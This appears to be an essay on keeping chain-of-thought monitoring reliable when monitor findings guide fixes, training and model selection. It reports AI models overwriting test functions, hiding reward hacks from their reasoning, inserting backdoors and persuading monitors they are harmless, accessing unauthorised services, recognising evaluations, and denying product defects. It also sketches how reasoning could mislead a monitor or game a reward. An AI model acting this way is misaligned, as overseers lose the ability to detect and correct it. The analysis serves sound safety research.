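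Outsiders can't run that comparison and have few substitutes for it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that companies publish four indicators: how natural the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how much misbehaviour monitors detect, and how much the reasoning helps them detect it. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none discloses all four. Even all four would not show which candidates a company rejected and why, so outsiders still could not tell how much of a change in monitorability came from selection.

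## Limiting the pressure when monitors guide fixes and releases

Companies publish a little more about what they do before they choose a model. A monitor flags a hack, and staff repair the training task or change the data. They train the model again, rerun the monitor and eventually choose a version to release. Information from the monitor can reach the next model at each of these steps.

### From a flag to a release

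The monitoring itself is the part that developers describe best. OpenAI monitored many of its large reinforcement learning runs before GPT-6 Astra. For Astra, it extended monitoring to all use of the model with tools, including evaluations and training runs. The monitor reads the chain of thought as well as the actions and pages staff who can stop the run.

Much less is public about what staff do with a flag. OpenAI penalises cheating and unauthorised actions during training, and is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's chain of thought. But its account of Astra's alignment training doesn't explain how it detects cheating, or how many loopholes it found because a model mentioned them in its reasoning. A monitor could find a hack in the reasoning, and an engineer could then write an automatic check that penalises the same hack in the code. Nobody would have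 graded the reasoning, but the monitor's findings would still have determined which hacks were penalised.

According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI also held back some of the larger reinforcement learning runs for later versions of Astra while it set stricter safety and security requirements for its training environments. It restarted one large run on 28 August. A requirement that applies to every environment can close loopholes that no monitor has flagged.

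Changing the training data is less dependable. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* lists several ways to do it. Developers can discard attempts that a classifier flags, or ask the model whether it misbehaved and discard the attempts where it says yes. They can also let one model hack freely, remove the hacks from its transcripts and train a second model on the rest. The post cites research by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which the second model still learned to hack, possibly because a model's text can pass on traits that readers can't see. A transcript that passes the monitor may therefore still be bad training data.

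To test the retrained model, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its staff's past use of Codex, its coding tool, and had GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra each continue them in a simulation. The monitor flagged 73 of Sol's continuations and 34 of Astra's for serious misbehaviour, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting data without asking. OpenAI based these judgements on the chain of thought, although it had found that Astra's chain of thought reveals less than Sol's.

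The flagged rate is the misbehaviour rate times the disclosure rate, so Astra misbehaved less than Sol if its disclosure rate was more than 34/73, or 47%, of Sol's. Astra's disclosure rate seems likely to have been that high for the kind of case OpenAI describes. In one case, Astra extracted a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages, which would show up in its actions whatever it wrote. A rate that high is less certain for subtler misbehaviour. OpenAI could settle much of this by running an actions-only monitor on the same continuations.

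Astra models had to pass alignment evaluations and go through a period of restricted use before staff could use them widely. In its sections on Astra's training and alignment, OpenAI doesn't report how many candidates it compared or whether the people choosing among them saw the flagged rates. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 summarizes the alignment risk as "very low", which Anthropic corrected from "low" in June 2026. Outsiders can't tell from that summary how the monitor's findings affected the choice of model.

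### Closing a loophole and penalising its description

Fixing a flaw works differently from penalising a model for mentioning it. In *Steering RL Training*, a small Qwen model could pass coding problems by overwriting the function that ran the tests. It learned to do this within about 80–100 training steps in every run the researchers observed, and the trained model cheated this way 79% of the time.

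Suppose that a monitor flags this hack whenever the model mentions it, and that an honest attempt would pass 30% of the time. The developer could penalise the flagged reasoning or lock the function so that the model can't overwrite it. The average reward for each kind of attempt would be:

| | No response | Penalty for flagged reasoning | Function locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks and mentions it | 1 | 0 | 0 |
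| Hacks without mentioning it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tries honestly | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

With the penalty, the model gets the most reward by hacking without revealing it in its chain of thought. Locking the function makes an honest attempt the most rewarded option, and the model gains nothing by describing the hack differently. The lock also blocks hacking attempts that the monitor would have missed.

The repair still leaves open any other loophole that the model exploits without mentioning it. Engineers can reduce this problem by treating each flagged loophole as an example of a type of flaw. After one model overwrites a test function, they can search every environment's code for test functions that a model could overwrite, and this search doesn't depend on what any model wrote.

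A search of this kind can also help estimate how many loopholes remain. Suppose the monitor leads engineers to 15 loopholes and a separate code review finds 12, of which 9 are on both lists. The monitor found 9 of the review's 12, or 75%. If the two methods are independent, the monitor's 15 are about 75% of all the loopholes, so there are about 20 in total. The two methods together found 18, so about two remain. The estimate is too low if reviewers tend to overlook the same hacks that models don't mention.

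### The dispute over training on monitors

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives the strictest rule in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). He says developers should train a model only on its final output, and never on how it reached that output or on any technique they use to examine how it did so, because they need that technique to detect misbehavior.

Mowshowitz thinks the rule is harder to follow than it looks, because any use of a monitor's findings that affects a model applies some pressure, and the pressure accumulates. He quotes a joke in which Frog puts the chain of thought in a box that blocks gradients, and Toad points out that there is still selection pressure. But a monitor is of little use if developers never act on its findings, and Mowshowitz doesn't ask them to stop acting on them. He calls the pressure "precious" and wants developers to use it wisely, so his position is closer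 to limiting indirect pressure than to forbidding it.

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argues for research on training with monitors that read a model's internal activations, such as probes. He argues that all training puts pressure on some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour. He sees no reason in principle why this should be acceptable for outputs but forbidden for internals, and thinks researchers should settle the question by experiment.

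Nanda expects training to favour whichever solution is easiest to learn. The probe has to be very robust if a model can do well only by fooling it, but if the model can also do well by behaving as intended, fooling the probe only has to be harder than learning the intended behaviour. He is more worried about retraining the probe every hundred steps or so, because this could teach the model to make its internals unreadable to any such probe. If the probe stays fixed, researchers can probably train a fresh one afterwards to check the result.

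This argument is weaker for chain-of-thought monitors. Nanda thinks using internals in training might be worth the risk partly because nobody has yet shown that internals make a good test, and he doesn't trust any existing lie detector. He accepts that the chain of thought is easy to read and clearly useful, so a developer loses more by spoiling it.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively recommends training against some monitors, possibly many, if they are strong and differ enough from one another. Its evidence includes an Anthropic experiment that trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to hide backdoors in code. The model used its reasoning to design subtler backdoors when it was trained against a monitor that saw only its output. When the monitor also saw its reasoning, the model used the reasoning to persuade the monitor that the backdoor was harmless. When the researchers used both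 monitors, the model couldn't use its reasoning to get more backdoors through without alerting the monitor that saw the reasoning.

This is encouraging, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 is an old model. GPT-6 Astra has far more control over its chain of thought and can solve much harder problems without one, so it might succeed where Sonnet 3.7 failed.

The post also suggests a more targeted response than penalising a flagged attempt. A language model would describe the misbehaviour in both specific and general terms, and the developer would derive a principle from the description, then train the model that misbehaved on examples of reasoning that applies the principle. The author expects this to produce less concealment than a penalty, and mainly recommends it for careless work and reward hacking. The author thinks a company that catches a model scheming should probably not deploy that model. The three-type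 model supports this caution, because training that removes only the schemers a monitor can detect leaves a larger share of schemers it can't detect.

Commenters objected most strongly to the idea that a developer might do without a held-out signal, a test kept out of training and development decisions. They argued that without one, developers can't tell whether training produced good behaviour or hidden misbehaviour. The author replied that developers can also reason about which outcome a training method makes more likely, and added that parents don't avoid teaching children good behaviour just so that they can test it later. The analogy is weak, as the author partly concedes. People who disagree about whether a method causes concealment have different intuitions about training, so they need a measurement to settle the question.

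Replying to Nanda, Bronson Schoen raised the more practical objection that companies will assume a useful method doesn't cause concealment until someone proves that it does. One commenter on the later post gave a possible example. OpenAI had trained its o3 model to reason about written safety rules, and the commenter had seen versions from before this training whose reasoning lacked the released model's extreme repetition of odd words. The commenter acknowledged that this doesn't prove such training has to make reasoning less legible, but noted that visible deterioration hadn't stopped OpenAI from using the method.

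On balance, Nanda has the better argument about research, because small experiments can test whether a method causes concealment without making anyone's monitor less reliable. The objectors are more convincing about the held-out signal, because a company training its strongest model risks much more, especially if its chain-of-thought monitor is the only good check it has.

### What each safeguard would catch

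A held-out monitor can catch a model that has learned to fool the monitor used in training. OpenAI already applies this principle to jailbreaks. Half the prompts in its fixed tests of Astra's jailbreak resistance came from an attacking model that OpenAI had never used to generate training data. But a second monitor that reads the same text can miss the same things, as Wong and colleagues found. A monitor that reads actions or internal activations is a better choice because it relies on different evidence. Staff also have to keep the monitor's results away from the engineers who choose the fixes, or it will gradually stop being held out.

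Behavioural tests with known answers can catch misbehaviour that the model never mentions, because they don't rely on anyone reading its reasoning. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of tests by Anthropic, reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of coding problems that had no honest solution, and on 20% when the prompt told it not to.

Such tests cover only the situations their designers thought of. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test that gave its models very hard hacking exercises and planted a tempting shortcut outside the assigned target. It did not create training tasks to match the test. Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of attempts and Astra in none. The UK AI Security Institute then tested a different situation, a simulated exercise where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 attempts when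 the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly.

A model may also behave well because it recognises the test. Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". Counting such mentions misses cases where the model recognises the test but doesn't write that down. *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5, reports that Mythos 5 doesn't always put its reasoning about being graded into words. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* points out that OpenAI doesn't report how often Sol avoided the planted shortcut in the runs where it had reasoned about how OpenAI would grade it.

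Publishing monitorability beside flagged rates would help readers see whether a model's record might be cleaner because it discloses less. OpenAI published both for Astra, but it measured monitorability on different tasks from those in the simulation. Disclosure can vary a lot between tasks, so the results don't settle whether Astra's disclosure rate was above the 47% threshold. Monitorability is also hard to measure for rare misbehaviour. Anwar and colleagues note that OpenAI's monitorability estimates for one kind of false promise by Sol each rested on only two to five responses.

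A log of how many candidates a company compared would show how far luck could explain the winner's score. If the company accepts any candidate whose result would occur by chance only 5% of the time, and it tests 16 candidates that are no better than the old model, there is a 56% chance that at least one will pass. Beren Millidge, quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, suggests using the standard statistical correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. Each of the 16 would then have to meet a threshold of about 0.3%. Millidge also suggests scrutinizing models more closely when they have gone through more rounds of adjustment.

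The correction accounts for luck but not for a monitor's blind spots. The log would be more useful if it also included each candidate's flagged rate and behavioural test results. Outsiders could then see whether the candidates differed mainly in how they behaved or in how much they disclosed.

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how to test whether a reward depends on the chain of thought. A developer samples finished attempts, changes only the chain of thought and scores them again. If the scores change by more than they do when the grader rescores unchanged attempts, the reasoning is affecting the reward.

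The article also recommends reading 100 random examples of what the reward code receives. If an error exposes the reasoning in 8% of episodes, as one of Anthropic's did, the chance of missing it in 100 examples is $0.92^{100}$, or about 0.02%. Anthropic's other error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so reading 100 examples would have at most a 1% chance of catching it. An automated version of the alteration test could check the tens of thousands of samples needed to find such a rare error. The article estimates that building a fairly reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

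If a grader penalises only mentions of hacking, paraphrasing harmless reasoning may not change its score. A developer testing the grader therefore has to insert into the reasoning the statements they most want to protect, such as a plan to cheat or a misaligned goal. Even then, the test detects only direct pressure, not spillover from rewards on outputs or the effects of patching and model selection.

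A similar test could be useful for selecting between candidates, though. A developer could take a candidate's runs, delete every admission of misbehaviour from the reasoning, leave the actions unchanged and run the monitor again. If the flagged rate falls from 2% to 0.5%, three quarters of the flags depended on those admissions. Choosing the candidate with the lowest flagged rate would then strongly favour models that don't admit misbehaviour in their reasoning. If the rate barely changes, the monitor relies mostly on actions, and the choice is safer.

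### Training a model to reason informatively

These safeguards are meant to keep monitorability from falling. *Monitorability Is Trainable*, the October 2026 paper by Anwar and colleagues, aims to raise it through a separate stage of training after the main one. The method rewards a chain of thought for helping to predict the output that follows it, as measured by the mutual-information score from their earlier work. It doesn't use a monitor's verdicts or labels for good and bad behaviour, so the model gets no direct information about how to fool a particular monitor.

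The new version divides the score by the length of the output and focuses on the least informative reasoning. It caps the reward at the 75th percentile within each group of responses to a prompt, so making the most informative quarter more informative earns no extra reward.

The researchers also limit how far the model can change the output that follows a given chain of thought. For a prompt $x$ and a chain of thought $z$, let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x,z)$ be the probability of output $o$ before this training and $\pi_\theta(o \mid x,z)$ the probability now. The size of the change is

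$$\chi^2 = \sum_o \frac{\big(\pi_\theta(o \mid x,z)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x,z)\big)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x,z)}$$

and training has to keep its average within a budget $\epsilon$, which was between 0.2 and 1 in the experiments. Suppose there are only two possible outputs, a hack and an honest solution. If a certain chain of thought led to a hack half the time and now does so 80% of the time, the change is 0.36. If it led to a hack 1% of the time and now does so half the time, the change is about 24. This makes it very expensive to turn innocent-looking text into a private signal for hacking.

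The mutual-information reward adjusts only the reasoning, and the limit only the output. The model can still write different chains of thought, so its behaviour can change greatly.

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become less informative in different ways. One was an open model with 120 billion parameters that they had trained to reason more briefly, which lowered its average monitorability on hard science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4, as graded by another language model. Training with the method recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss. Companies have a financial reason to shorten reasoning, so this may be the most common kind of damage the method could repair.

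The second was the small coding model that had learned to hide its hacks. After retraining, it hid fewer hacks, mostly because it hacked less. To find out why, the researchers gave the retrained model's chains of thought to the original model and had it write code from them. The original model solved 47.6% of the problems this way, compared with 12% using its own reasoning. It could already write honest code after honest reasoning, and retraining made honest reasoning more common.

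Without the limit on changes, the monitor caught 54.5% of the remaining hacks, compared with 37.4% with the limit. But it also wrongly flagged 20.1% of the other runs instead of 3.9%, and the model solved fewer than half as many problems.

The third was the customer-support model that had read documents about a monitor. It denied a known defect in 55.6% of the relevant conversations, and the monitor caught 39.5% of these denials. Anwar and colleagues also report a denial rate of 75.7% for this set-up. After training, the model denied defects 24.5% of the time, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials. The share of conversations with an undetected denial therefore fell from about 34% to about 2%. Most of the improvement came from disclosure.

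The method also helped models that nobody had deliberately degraded. On three sets of harmful requests, monitors reading a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning became better at predicting whether it would respond safely. On the compressed model, the training didn't meaningfully increase controllability once the researchers accounted for reasoning length.

The results vary a lot between runs. The customer-support model's average denial rate was 14.1% after 500 steps and 24.5% after 700, with a standard error of 11 percentage points. In one experiment on ethical judgements, the reasoning roughly doubled in length after 50 steps and kept growing. The researchers disclose that they chose to report step 50 after seeing this, and a log of candidates should include this kind of detail. They haven't tested whether the gains persist through further training or pressure from a monitor, or whether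 the method works on stronger models whose reasoning has deteriorated naturally.

### Ways to game the measure

Mutual information measures how well one variable predicts another, regardless of what the words mean. Suppose a model hacks half the time, and always writes "I will solve this honestly" before a hack and "I will cheat" before an honest solution. Its reasoning carries one bit of information about its behaviour, the same as if the statements were true, but a monitor that takes the text literally will be wrong every time.

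The limit on changes penalizes a model for inventing such a code during training. It doesn't protect against a code the model already has, because it measures changes from the model at the start of this training. If the starting model has learned to conceal its hacks, the limit also preserves any misleading link between that model's reasoning and its outputs. Developers would do better to measure changes from an earlier version they trust, if they have one.

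A model could also raise its score by drafting the whole program in its chain of thought and then repeating it as the output, because the reasoning would predict the output almost perfectly. A monitor that sees only the reasoning can find a hack in the draft, but a monitor that reads the output could find the same hack there. The draft doesn't help detect sandbagging, because copying a wrong answer into the reasoning earns the same reward whether or not the mistake is deliberate.

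The measure also gives little reward for disclosing a habit that never varies. In the coding experiment, each group contained eight responses. If all eight use the same hack in nearly the same code, every chain of thought predicts every output equally well, so the reward is close to zero whether or not the reasoning mentions the hack. This could be a problem for models like Yan and Hewitt's, which learned fixed habits from faulty rewards and rarely wrote about them.

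A developer can check for copying by giving one monitor only the output and another both the output and the reasoning, on tasks where hidden tests show what the model did. If the second monitor does no better after training than before, the reasoning has become more predictive without giving the monitor new information. In the coding experiment, the monitor received only the reasoning, so the results can't rule out copying.
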